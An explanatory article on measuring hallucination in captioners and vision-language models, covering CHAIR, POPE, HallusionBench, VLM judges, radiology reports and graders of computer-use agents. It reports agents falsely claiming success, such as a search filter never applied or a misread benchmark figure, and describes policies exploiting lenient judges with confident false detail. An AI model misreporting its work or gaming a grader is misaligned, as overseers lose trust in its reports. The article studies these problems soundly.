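One photograph shows a woman talking on a phone, with no bench. The captioner Neural Baby Talk generated "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", which scored 0.87 on CIDEr. Another captioner, TopDown, generated "A woman is talking on a cell phone", which is accurate but scored 0.54. CHAIRi is 1/3 for the first caption, because one of the three objects it mentions is not in the photograph, and zero for the second.

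The longer caption has more phrases that can match. If a human caption describes the woman as sitting, "sitting on a" earns credit whatever she is sitting on. Suppose a captioner in self-critical training sampled the false caption, and choosing the most probable word at each step gave the true one. The sampled caption would have an advantage of 0.87 − 0.54 = 0.33, and the update would make all its words more probable, including "bench".

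Captions without hallucinations get higher CIDEr scores on average, but the correlation is weak, at 0.26 for FC's captions and 0.19 for TopDown's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Rohrbach and colleagues also asked people to rate captions of 500 photographs from 1 to 5. CIDEr alone had a correlation of 0.28 with these ratings, and adding a CHAIR score raised it to 0.32.

Rohrbach and colleagues hypothesise that self-critical training increases hallucination because CIDEr penalises it too little. The weak correlations fit this explanation, but the researchers did not test it directly by retraining the captioners with a reward that also penalises mentioning objects absent from the image.

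The reward for these captions came from CIDEr, not a VLM. CIDEr scores a caption by its similarity to human captions, without using the image. It cannot hallucinate, because it makes no statement about the image, but training on it still made some captioners hallucinate more. Some newer captioners learn from VLM judges, which receive the image but can misread it.

Later captioners trained on millions of images with text showed a similar effect, mainly on unfamiliar images. In *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested VinVL Base with and without self-critical training. With it, the share of captions mentioning an absent object rose only from 10.0% to 10.9% on COCO photographs. On photographs of objects outside COCO's categories, the share rose from 21.2% to 32.1%, while the CIDEr score improved from 83.1 to 87.5. For OFA Large, the share fell from 8.9% to 8.1%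 on COCO but rose from 10.2% to 12.4% on the unfamiliar photographs. Dai and colleagues think self-critical training leads captioners to include more detail at the risk of getting it wrong. In one example, OFA Large described a mirror on a chest of drawers that had none.

### Errors from the image and errors from language

To investigate the causes, Rohrbach and colleagues trained two simple predictors. One used only the image and gave a probability for each type of object. The other used only the preceding words and ranked the possible next words. For an absent object w in a caption,

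image consistency = P(w | image), and language consistency = 1/R(w),

where R(w) is the word's rank in the second predictor's list. One captioner wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" about a picture with no fork. The language predictor ranked "fork" first, so the language consistency was 1. The image predictor's top guesses were bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, so this error probably came from language.

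They then removed parts of TopDown one at a time. In these runs, the full model hallucinated in 10.8% of captions and a version without attention in 14.2%. Replacing its map of local image features with a single summary of the whole image raised the rate to 25.7%. The versions that hallucinated more tended to make errors like the language predictor's, while the others' errors were closer to the image predictor's. FC's errors also went from more language-like to more image-like during ordinary training, which suggests that it learned to write fluently before it learned to use the image.

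The hallucinated objects also suggest a language prior. For almost every captioner, the most common hallucinated object was a dining table, often after words such as "sitting" or "top". TopDown's hallucination rate rose from 8.4% to 11.3% on a test set with pairs of objects that had never appeared together in the training captions. Rohrbach and colleagues did not compare the consistency scores of captioners with and without self-critical training, so their tests link hallucination to language priors but don't show that the CIDEr reward strengthened those priors.

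Absent objects also tended to come late in the sentence, at the sixth word on average, perhaps because earlier words had prompted them. Newer models show the same pattern. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, tried to detect absent objects using only their position in the caption. Across six open VLMs, an absent object came later than a real one in 79.7% of comparisons on average. The best of seven purpose-built detection methods reached 81.3%.

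### Where CHAIR is still used and what it misses

Researchers still use CHAIR to test open VLMs, usually by having a model write detailed descriptions of 500 COCO photographs, as described in *Focus Matters* (2026). *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (Jeong, Choi and Yu, 2026) reports that 52.6% of descriptions by LLaVA-1.5-7B and 31.6% of those by Qwen2.5-VL-7B mention objects that are not in the photograph. These rates are much higher than those from 2018, partly because a long description has more chances to include an error. Absent objects make up 15.6% and 9.6% of all objects the two models mention, compared with 5.4–12.9% for the 2018 captioners.

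A caption that names no objects gets a perfect CHAIR score, as *OVFact* (2025) points out. Researchers therefore often also report an F1 score, which falls when a description leaves out real objects. In Jeong and colleagues' tests, one method for reducing hallucination lowered LLaVA's CHAIRs from 52.6% to 42.4%, but F1 also fell, from 80.7 to 75.6. A captioner trained only to lower CHAIR could learn to name fewer objects.

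CHAIR also misses any error outside its list, such as a mention of a guitar that isn't in the photograph, a wrong colour or a wrong action. It can't detect an invented second person if the photograph already contains one. It also raises false alarms because it matches words without their context. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that CHAIR counted the colour orange as the fruit, and they note that it would count "people" as a hallucination if a caption said that an empty park looked like a good place for people to enjoy.

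Later benchmarks cover more kinds of error, and newer metrics accept a wider vocabulary. *ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to extract the objects from a caption and compared them by meaning with the objects in the image. Experts labelled the errors in a set of test captions, including wrong verbs and relations, which CHAIR was not designed to detect. In captions with errors, CHAIR identified an error in 6.7% of cases and ALOHa in 20.3%. But when the error was a COCO object swapped for a similar one, CHAIR identified it in 79% of cases and ALOHa in 40%.

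## How hallucination is measured in current models and in the models that grade them

CHAIR counts absent objects in whatever a model writes, so its result depends on the length of the text. Li, Du and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, using some of the first chat models that accepted images. Of the objects LLaVA mentioned, 10.5% were absent when it was asked for a short caption of each photograph, and 18.8% when it was asked for a brief description. InstructBLIP had the lowest rates with both prompts, about 2.5%, but its captions averaged about eight words, while LLaVA's averaged between 64 and 91.

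### Yes-or-no questions about objects

Li and colleagues replaced the caption with fixed questions. Their test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), works like this:

1. Take 500 COCO photographs in which annotators have outlined several kinds of object.
2. For each photograph, pick three objects that are present and three that are absent.
3. Ask "Is there a … in the image?" about each one. This gives 3,000 questions, and "yes" is correct for half of them.
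4. Compare the answers with the annotations.

POPE has three versions, which differ only in how they pick the absent objects. For a photograph of a laid table, the random version might use a snowboard. The popular version uses objects that are common in the whole collection, such as a car. The adversarial version uses objects that often appear alongside the ones in the photograph, such as a knife, so it is the most direct test of a language prior.

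Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of present objects that the model recognises. The main score, F1, combines them as 2PR/(P + R). Li and colleagues also report the yes-rate, the share of questions that the model answers "yes", which should be 50%.

InstructBLIP's results on the adversarial version show why the yes-rate matters. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

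| | Model answers "yes" | Model answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | 1,400 | 100 |
| Object absent | 669 | 831 |

Accuracy is (1,400 + 831)/3,000, or 74.4%, and F1 is 78.5%. But the model answered "yes" to 69.0% of the questions and reported 669 of the 1,500 absent objects as present, a false positive rate of 44.6%. On the random version, the false positive rate is 16.5%. In an extreme case, LLaVA answered "yes" to 99.1% of the adversarial questions. Always answering "yes" gives an accuracy of only 50% but an F1 of 66.7%.

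F1 can also rank two models in the wrong order for a developer who mainly wants to avoid false reports. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) tested 17 newer open models. On the adversarial version, InternVL2.5-8B had a higher F1 than PaliGemma-3B (85.6% compared with 84.7%) because it recognised more of the objects that were present. But it also reported 346 absent objects as present, while PaliGemma reported only 78.

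Models' yes-or-no answers on POPE match what they write in captions. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" about 1,445 objects and mentioned only five of them in its captions. Li and colleagues also found that rewording POPE's question changed the F1 score much less than rewording the captioning prompt changed the CHAIR score. This second result is weaker evidence because they tested LLaVA, which answers "yes" to nearly every question and would therefore get a stable score under any wording.

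### Wrong labels and worn-out tests

POPE takes its correct answers from COCO's annotations, which contain mistakes. Neuhaus and Hein had two people recheck all 500 photographs. Of the official "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous. For example, annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli. The "no" answers were more reliable, with 1.7% wrong and 4.3% ambiguous. Most of the wrong "no" answers involved objects that are easy to miss, such as a person behind glass.

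After the labels were corrected, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth by average F1, and Ovis2-4B rose from third to first. Models inclined to answer "yes" had been getting credit for matching incorrect "yes" labels. On the random version, false positives almost doubled for most models after the correction.

Label errors matter more as models improve, because they make up a growing share of the apparent mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that answers some questions after a single view of the image and looks more closely for others. According to POPE's labels, 234 of its single-view answers were wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 were right and 41 were about ambiguous objects, which left 56 real errors. Correcting the labels doesn't make the test harder, and Neuhaus and Hein note that many models already exceed 90% on both present and absent objects. A score of 95% on POPE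 now shows mainly that a model can recognise everyday objects in ordinary photographs.

### Changing the picture

*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a test in which the correct answer depends on which version of an image the model receives. It has 1,129 yes-or-no questions about 346 images, including charts, maps, optical illusions and short sequences of frames. People edited 181 of the images by hand. In one map, they swapped Delaware and Arizona. A model that gives the same answer about which state is further north with this edited map as without it is relying on what it learned in training.

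The strictest score, question-pair accuracy, gives credit for a question only if the model answers it correctly for every version of the image. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4V answered 67.6% of individual questions correctly but only 31.4% of question pairs. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 47.1% on individual questions and 9.5% on pairs, compared with 46.0% and 15.6% for random answers. LLaVA did worse than chance on pairs because it often gave the same answer for different versions of an image. It answered "yes" 27 percentage points more often than it should have, and about three quarters of its wrong answers were "yes".

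Guan and colleagues also used the pairs to sort errors by cause. If a model was right about the original image and repeated its answer for the edited one, they attributed the error to its prior knowledge. For GPT-4V, they attributed 22% of the failures to prior knowledge and 46% to misreading the image, while the cause of the rest was unclear. In the CounterCount experiments, however, prior expectations accounted for most of the errors, so the share due to each cause depends on the pictures.

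The scores below for more recent models come from two Wizwand leaderboard pages, *Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation on HallBench* for the 2025 results and *Multimodal Hallucination Assessment on HallusionBench* for the 2026 results.

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | September 2025 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | September 2025 | 65.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | April 2026 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | April 2026 | 67.4 |
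| Qwen3.5-27B | April 2026 | 70.0 |

On another leaderboard, LLM Stats' *Hallusion Bench*, the 16 models average 63.8. An overall score can mean accuracy on individual questions, accuracy on pairs or an average of several measures, so these numbers can't be reliably compared with GPT-4V's. They suggest that models still have more room to improve on HallusionBench than on POPE, but the questions have been public since 2023, and newer models may have trained on them.

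### Tests that a model can pass without the image

Models can answer many questions in some vision benchmarks from the text alone. Asadi and colleagues gave four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the questions from six established benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy. Lucky guesses account for some of this, since the calculation does not subtract the score expected by chance, but not all of it. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed all the leading models they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

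A model can therefore score well on such a benchmark while ignoring the picture. In a separate test, Phantom-0, Asadi and colleagues measured how often models describe images they weren't given, and found that the rate depends on the prompt. When the prompt included extra instructions of the kind developers commonly use in evaluations, most models invented an image 90–100% of the time.

Scoring these descriptions is harder when the model receives a wrong image instead of none. If a question about a kitchen comes with a photograph of a garage, a model that describes the garage has invented nothing, but a grader who reads only the text can't tell. Ahmed and colleagues therefore gave their judge, GPT-5.5, captions of the images the model had received, and compared its verdicts with 420 human labels. People also found some of these cases difficult, and two annotators disagreed on 46 of the 140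 responses where the wrong image came from the same subject area as the right one.

### Marking the false words in an answer

Yes-or-no questions cannot show what a model adds when it writes freely, and automatic scoring of free text introduces errors. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares several automatic scoring methods on 2,170 questions about objects, misleading instructions and facts about the world. The simplest method counts a response as hallucinated if it matches a false answer that annotators listed in advance. The annotators listed fewer than one false answer per question on average, and the method misses any that they did not list.

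By that score, Qwen3-VL-8B hallucinated in 32.7% of responses and the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 29.8%. The newer model also failed on 98% of the questions it should have refused, compared with 88% for the older one. GPT-5.2 likewise hallucinated more than GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning and helpfulness can make a model's answers less faithful to the image, but successive models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether that training is the cause. How much a model appears to hallucinate also depends on the scoring. Gemini models wrote long answers and did badly on the simple score, but when the researchers split each answer into separate claims and checked them one by one, Gemini did not hallucinate much more than GPT. All these rates come from ordinary questions. Hallucination increased when the researchers rewrote the questions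 and altered the images to mislead the models, which made the average prompt about 17 times as long.

The most detailed method is to have people mark the false words. Mickus and colleagues collected 18,400 answers from five open models in four languages, many of them about odd subjects such as three-legged cats. Three annotators marked every hallucinated stretch of text in each answer. Because answers from today's models soon stop being typical, the researchers added 1,600 samples with deliberate mistakes. People wrote 400 of these, and the other 1,200 are machine translations that people checked and corrected. Annotators agreed with each other more on these samples than on the models' answers. Scoring ten automatic judges on the human-written samples also put them in roughly the same order as scoring them on the models' answers, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.92.

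The SHROOM-Visions competition uses this dataset to test programs that locate false spans. One score, intersection over union, divides the number of characters that both the program and the annotators marked by the number that either marked. If an annotator marks "a red mug" and the program marks only "red", the score is 3/9, or 0.33, although both found the same error. In *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026) combined five VLMs and kept the characters that at least two of them marked. Their system ranked first in three of the four languages, with an average intersection over union of 0.49.

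The annotators also disagreed with each other, so a program can hardly be expected to agree with them much more closely than they agreed with one another. In the training data, 80–86% of the characters that counted as hallucinated had been marked by only one of the three annotators. Some annotators had marked a correct guess at where a photograph was taken, because nothing in the picture confirmed it. An average of 2.07 annotators had marked each character that all five VLMs flagged, compared with 0.45 for characters that only one VLM flagged.

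Like CHAIR, span marking favors short answers, because Mickus and colleagues check whether what the model wrote is true of the image, not whether it describes everything in it.

### Judges that misread what they grade

Human marking is slow, so researchers often use a VLM to find hallucinations in the output of other VLMs. The judging model can make the same kind of error it is supposed to count. Mickus and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B to select answers that probably contained hallucinations. It raised many false alarms and missed many errors that people found. When choosing among six labels, including "no hallucination", it agreed with at least one of the three annotators on 66% of the human-written samples and on 46–57% of the model-written answers, depending on the model.

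One way to limit this is to give the judge a written correct answer instead of the image. For HallusionBench, Guan and colleagues asked GPT-4 only whether a model's answer agreed with the written one. This grading put GPT-4V's accuracy at 65.3%, close to the 67.6% from human graders. The method requires a correct answer written in advance, which a judge that rewards new attempts during training usually doesn't have.

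### Benchmarks for judges

Several benchmarks test the graders. A typical item contains an image, a question and two answers, one of which people preferred. The grader picks an answer, and its accuracy is the share of items on which it picks the one people preferred. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes the main benchmarks. MLLM-as-a-Judge came first, and VL-RewardBench concentrates on cases that are difficult for strong models. Multimodal RewardBench adds expert knowledge and safety, and Judge Anything adds video and audio. Robotics has its own benchmarks, such as RoboRewardBench.

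Zou and colleagues ran two of these benchmarks with the images and again without them:

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with → without images | VL-RewardBench, with → without images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% → 65.5% | 61.1% → 57.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% → 64.9% | 56.3% → 53.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3% → 62.5% | 59.5% → 55.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.0% → 60.0% | 48.8% → 46.3% |

These judges are older than the best models of 2026. Still, removing the evidence lowered their scores by at most about four points, and LLaVA scored slightly higher on one benchmark without it.

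The explanation might lie in the items rather than the judges. If the better answer is usually obvious from the text, even a judge that examines the image carefully will do almost as well without it. Zou and colleagues tested this by grouping the items by which answer was more informative, meaning richer in detail and explanation. In one example, the task is to name a park. One answer correctly states that the name isn't visible. The other gives a name and falsely adds that it is inscribed on a bench. The judge preferred the second answer, although the same model, when given the question directly, replied that the image did not show the name.

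On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o was 59 percentage points less accurate when the more informative answer was wrong, which was the case for 32% of the items. Given its overall accuracy of 66.5%, this implies that GPT-4o was right about 85% of the time when the more informative answer was correct and about 26% of the time when it was wrong, below the 50% expected by chance. The judge strongly prefers detail, and the benchmark's mix of items hides part of the problem.

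Length explains only some of this preference. GPT-4o's gap was still 44.6 points after the researchers equalised the answers' lengths. A more effective remedy was to have the judge first correct whatever in the candidate answers conflicted with the image, then compare the originals with the corrected version. This improved accuracy by up to 9.8%. The method relies on the judge reading the image correctly, which is plausible for the park bench but less so for small or crowded scenes.

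### When a verdict should change

A judge of behaviour has to tell a success from a failure that looks much like it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) using MiniGrid, a set of simple simulated rooms where an agent opens doors, handles objects and avoids hazards. For each successful run, they changed one detail of the world and replayed the same actions, so that the run failed. The simulator supplied the true outcome. A good judge should accept the first run and reject the second. Its verdict on a run should also stay the same when the format of the frames changes, for example from separate images to a single storyboard.

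Consistency was a poor sign of reliability. GPT-5.4 gave identical verdicts whether it saw runs as storyboards or as separate images, but only because it rejected nearly everything, including 94% of the successful runs. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted no successful runs as storyboards and 59% as separate images, while GPT-4o accepted 28% and 78%. The prompt wording also differed between the two formats, and across all ten models the improvement in telling successes from failures was not statistically significant. These results show that a verdict can depend on how a run is presented, but not that separate images are generally better.

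In another version of the test, the judges also had reference material. GPT-5.4 accepted 75% of successes but also 50% of failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 25% of successes and 8% of failures. On a larger set of 432 pairs, GPT-5.4 judged both runs correctly in 32.2% of pairs and Sonnet 4.6 in 8.8%. Tossing a coin for each run would get 25% of pairs right.

Part of the difficulty is in reading the images. In a separate comparison on 98 pairs, GPT-5.4 judged 46.9% of pairs correctly from images and 76.5% correctly from the simulator's description of each state. It still got about a quarter of the pairs wrong with the description, so even perfect perception would not have made it a reliable judge. MiniGrid's small coloured squares are also unlike most of what these models learn from, so the models may do better on ordinary video.

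### Why test accuracy says little about safety as a reward

A benchmark fixes the mix of items, while a policy in training changes it, as in the example of the drawer robot. If q is the share of comparisons in which the more informative answer is false, GPT-4o's approximate accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge is

accuracy = 0.85(1 − q) + 0.26q.

At the benchmark's share of 32%, the formula gives an accuracy of 66%. When Zou and colleagues rebalanced the items to a share of 50%, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%, as the formula would suggest. A policy that learns to add confident false detail raises the share q further, and at 100% the formula gives an accuracy of 26%.

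Accuracy also counts both kinds of error equally, but when success is rare, wrongly rewarding failures matters more than missing successes. Two judges with the error rates of InternVL2.5-8B and PaliGemma-3B on POPE's adversarial questions would have similar accuracies on a balanced test, at 84.5% and 86.1%, and the first would have the higher F1 score. If only 20 of 1,000 attempts succeeded, however, the first judge would reward about 18 successes and 226 failures, and the second about 15 successes and 51 failures. Real successes would make up roughly 8% of the first judge's rewards and 23% of the second's.

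A fixed test may also lack examples of behaviour that emerges later in training, and ordinary accuracy predicted exploitation poorly in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. A developer choosing a vision-language judge would learn more from its false positive rate on each kind of failure, measured with matched pairs and with the image removed as a control. Those rates describe only the version of the policy that produced the attempts, so the developer would have to measure them again on new attempts as training continues.

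## False readings that feed decisions: conversations, medical images and computer screens

A hallucination can lead to further errors even if no model is trained on it. When a vision-language model writes a false sentence, that sentence becomes part of the input for its next answer. People may also act on the sentence, and a model that controls a computer may click on the wrong thing because of it.

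### Conversations that begin with a false description

Zhong, Feng and colleagues named and measured this effect in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024). In their opening example, a model misdescribes a street and then advises a visually impaired person to cross, but it gives the right advice when asked the same question without the earlier description.

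In a pilot with three models, they waited for a model to hallucinate while describing an image, then asked about the false detail. Even on questions that the model could answer correctly in a fresh conversation, more than 59% of the answers repeated the hallucination. For the main experiment they scripted the mistakes, so that every model faced the same ones:

1. Take a question about a photograph with a known answer, such as the colour of a boy's trousers.
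2. Have ChatGPT write a false answer and a detailed description of the photograph that agrees with it.
3. Insert the description into the conversation as the model's own earlier reply.
4. Ask the question, with the photograph still in the input.

The researchers built 4,973 such conversations. For comparison, they also asked the questions in three other ways: alone, after a true description, and after an unrelated exchange. The table gives the accuracy of four models.

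| Model | Question alone | After a true description | After an unrelated exchange | After a false description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.2% | 89.3% | 65.4% | 15.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 77.9% | 87.8% | 74.6% | 20.0% |
| CogVLM | 75.2% | 93.2% | 74.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4V | 60.5% | – | – | 52.0% |

An unrelated exchange lowered LLaVA's score by only six points, so a longer conversation explains little of its 56-point fall. The models seem to rely on text whenever it contains an answer, which helps them when the description is true and misleads them when it is false. LLaVA now gave the scripted false answer to 78% of the questions it had answered correctly when they were asked on their own. A version of LLaVA with nearly twice as many parameters did no better.

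GPT-4V was much harder to mislead, and it sometimes corrected the earlier description. But it refused about 12% of the questions when asked them on their own, so its 8.5-point drop may understate the effect.

Adding "Please answer the question based on the given image" did not help LLaVA, whose accuracy fell slightly further, to 13.4%. Zhong and colleagues had more success by changing how the model picks its words. At each step, their method computes the scores for the next token (the logits) with and without the earlier conversation, then mixes them:

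α × logits(image, question) + (1 − α) × logits(image, conversation, question).

The weight α increases when the image strongly affects the model's prediction. This raised LLaVA's accuracy after a false description to 32.8%, still less than half its score on the questions alone.

Newer models make similar errors in longer conversations. *MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 2,000 dialogues of six questions each. The first two questions are about the contents of a photograph. The third assumes something false, for example by asking why an absent animal is running. The fourth refers to the falsehood with a pronoun, and the fifth asks the model to draw a conclusion from it. The last tells the model to look closely at the image again.

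Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 62% of the first questions correctly but only 11% of the fifth. GPT-5 fell from 68% to 49%, and it answered the third, fourth and fifth questions all correctly in only 23% of dialogues. Seed-1.6 did best on that last measure, at 42%.

These declines don't measure snowballing alone, because the simulated user introduces the false premise and each turn asks a different kind of question. GPT-5's accuracy had already dropped to 39% at the second turn, which asks about finer details. GPT-5 also graded all the answers, including its own, but its grades correlated strongly with those of three human experts.

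On the sixth question, accuracy recovered to 74% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 78% for GPT-5, both higher than on the first. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the false text suppresses the visual evidence without erasing it. A reminder to look again therefore seems to help newer models more than it helped LLaVA in 2024. But the reminder also hints that something in the conversation was wrong, and a user who believes the false description has no reason to give that hint.

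### Invented findings in medical images

A false description matters more when a doctor might treat a patient because of it. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* compares radiologists' chest X-ray reports from an emergency department with reports by five AI models. Reviewers found hallucinations in 0.3% of AIRead's reports (4 of 1,425), 5.4% of MedGemma's, 11.0% of Lingshu's, 12.3% of MedVersa's and 17.4% of MAIRA-2's. They found one in the radiologists' reports, which turned out to be a matter of interpretation.

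Reports with a low hallucination rate can still be inaccurate, because a radiologist or model can also miss or misjudge a finding. In cases originally read by resident radiologists, reviewers had clinically significant disagreements with 13.3% of the residents' reports and 5.6% of AIRead's.

General-purpose chat models did far worse in *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, which covers X-rays, CT and MRI. They hallucinated in 74.4% of 2,520 assessments, with rates ranging from 51.7% for Gemini 2.0 to 82.8% for Perplexity AI. Most of the errors were invented findings. The models mistook the type of scan or the body part much less often, so a report could get both right and still describe disease that wasn't there. These rates are not directly comparable with those from the X-ray comparison, which used different images and models. The models in this study are also older than the best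 ones of late 2026.

Giving the models information about the patient reduced the share of assessments with invented findings from 81.4% to 67.4%. The models may have read the scans better with context, or the context may have made their guesses more accurate. The second explanation is plausible because Asadi and colleagues' text-only model beat radiologists on a chest X-ray benchmark without receiving any X-rays.

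These rates count errors in text, not wrong treatments. The reviewers caught the errors because they were looking for them. A doctor who also examines the scan might catch an invented fracture at once, but a tired doctor might copy it into the patient's record. *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* warns that confident false findings endanger diagnosis and clinicians' trust, and that human review of every output is not practical in routine care. The concern is reasonable, but the harm is presumed, and measuring it would require comparing doctors' decisions with and without the model's report.

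### Acting on a misread screen

An agent that operates a computer repeats a loop in which a program takes a screenshot, the model writes some reasoning and chooses an action, such as a click at a certain position, and the computer carries it out. The agent's earlier reasoning usually stays in its input, so one misreading can affect many later steps, much as a false description does in a conversation.

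Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, describe a shopping task in which the user wanted the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote in its reasoning that this was the right one. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, give a subtler example. An agent had to find out how well a captioning model performed. The page on its screen showed an improvement of 2.8% in CIDEr, but the agent reported 6.2%.

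Developers often use another model to grade such runs. The grader receives the user's instruction and a record of the run, which may include screenshots, actions, the agent's reasoning and its final answer. In the shopping task, the grader accepted the agent's statement that it had opened the correct product. In another example from Lù and colleagues, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the grader repeated this as fact. The agent's false statement misled the grader, as the scripted descriptions misled LLaVA.

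Graders also report events that didn't happen. In one case, a user asked an agent to buy a box of cereal, and the agent put it in the cart and stopped. The grader wrote that the agent had "identified and purchased" the cereal.

### How often graders accept failed runs

Lù and colleagues had six experts label 1,302 runs by web agents, then tested twelve graders on them. Tencent's Youtu-Agent team built a similar test for desktop software, *CUARewardBench* (2025), from 139 successful and 133 failed runs. A grader's precision is the share of its accepted runs that succeeded, and its recall is the share of successful runs that it accepted.

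| Test | Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewardBench | GPT-4o, final screenshot | 68.1% | 80.3% |
| AgentRewardBench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, final screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| AgentRewardBench | Qwen2.5-VL, final screenshot | 64.5% | 86.1% |
| AgentRewardBench | Hand-written rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| CUARewardBench | Qwen2.5-VL-32B, lenient prompt | 70.9% | 80.6% |
| CUARewardBench | GLM-4.5V, lenient prompt | 76.8% | 92.8% |
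| CUARewardBench | GLM-4.5V, strict prompt | 82.9% | 77.0% |
| CUARewardBench | Three verdicts that all agree | 89.8% | 56.8% |

None of the models in AgentRewardBench reached a precision of 70%, so more than 30% of the runs they accepted were failures. The hand-written rules made fewer such errors but rejected many successful runs. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park.

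About half the runs in CUARewardBench were successes. If only one in ten were, GLM-4.5V's precision with the strict prompt would fall to about 34% at the same error rates.

These errors can lead a developer to choose the wrong agent. On one set of web tasks, a GPT-4o grader put the success rate at 52.6% for a Qwen2.5-VL agent and 50.0% for a GPT-4o agent. The experts put the rates at 33.3% and 42.3%.

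As with Zou and colleagues' judges, the final screenshot helped surprisingly little. A GPT-4o mini grader had a precision of 64.5% with the screenshot. Without the screenshot or any text version of the final page, it still reached 60.7% from the record of the agent's reasoning and actions. This suggests that the grader relied heavily on the agent's own account.

The experts' labels are not perfect either. Rosset and colleagues applied their own guidelines to 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's experts had marked as successes, and counted 8 of them as failures. In one of these, the agent was supposed to find a desktop screenshot but chose a mobile one. If the experts were generally too generous, the graders' true precision could be even lower than published.

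The Youtu-Agent team also examined 53 of GLM-4.5V's errors:

- 19 were errors of reasoning. In one case the grader recognised that the agent had set the decimal separator correctly, then argued itself out of it.
- 16 were visual errors. An agent had to strike through a line of text but missed the last few characters, and the grader did not notice.
- 9 came from misunderstanding an action, such as failing to recognise that the agent had clicked "OK".
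- 8 came from a lack of knowledge about the software. One agent magnified the whole screen when the user wanted larger text, and the grader accepted it.
- In the last case, the agent had to compress an image to under 600 KB, but no screenshot showed the file size.

So even perfect reading of the screen would have left most of these errors in place. Some of the visual errors may come from shrunken screenshots. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes that developers often have to shrink the images to include every screenshot from a long run, which can hide a small but decisive detail. But a sharper image would not reveal the missing file size. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) therefore proposes checking the state of the computer itself. Its 321 test runs include failures that look right on the screen but leave the wrong files or settings behind.

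### Stricter graders

According to *OS-Themis* (2026), one common type of grader checks the states of a run in order and stops as soon as one appears to meet the goal, so a single false "yes" is enough to make it accept a failed run. If each of 20 screenshots had an independent 2% chance of a false "yes", the grader would accept about a third of all failed runs. The more elaborate grader in *OS-Themis* improved precision by 29.6% and recall by 16.9% on average over DigiRL, an earlier system.

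Rosset and colleagues designed their grader, the Universal Verifier, mainly to catch hallucinations. It works roughly like this:

1. A model writes a list of criteria from the user's instruction alone, before it receives the run. When one call did both jobs, the model tended to write criteria that the agent had already met.
2. It scores every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and keeps the most relevant ones.
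3. It grades the run from the agent's text, then again with the screenshots. A difference between the two grades suggests that the agent claimed something the screen does not support.
4. It checks for unwanted side effects, such as an extra product in the cart, and gives a final verdict.

A run with 47 screenshots took 65 model calls. The researchers compared the result with two earlier graders on 140 runs that their own experts had labelled and 106 that outside annotators had labelled. Each table cell gives the figure for the 140 runs, then the figure for the 106.

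| Grader | Model | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45%, 60% | 24%, 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10%, 28% | 44%, 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22%, 40% | 33%, 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7%, 26% | 57%, 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1%, 8% | 32%, 31% |

Switching the older graders to a newer model removed many of their false positives, but they then rejected more successes. With the same model, the Universal Verifier accepted fewer failures and agreed better with people overall, so its design seems to matter too. The second set is the fairer test because the researchers used the first while refining the verifier. The verifier still rejected nearly a third of the successes in both sets, which is a large loss if successes are rare.

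This experiment also measured how a model's verdict changes human decisions. The outside annotators first judged the runs on their own, then read the verifier's reasoning. They changed 34 of their verdicts (16.6%) on whether a run had succeeded, 31 of them from success to failure. One annotator admitted assuming that some parcel shops offered the usual services, although no screenshot showed them. People, like models, evidently fill gaps with what is usually true. The annotators' explanations suggest that most of the changes were improvements, but some annotators may have deferred to the verifier because its argument was detailed. The same tendency would make a false argument harmful.

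### When the verdict trains the agent

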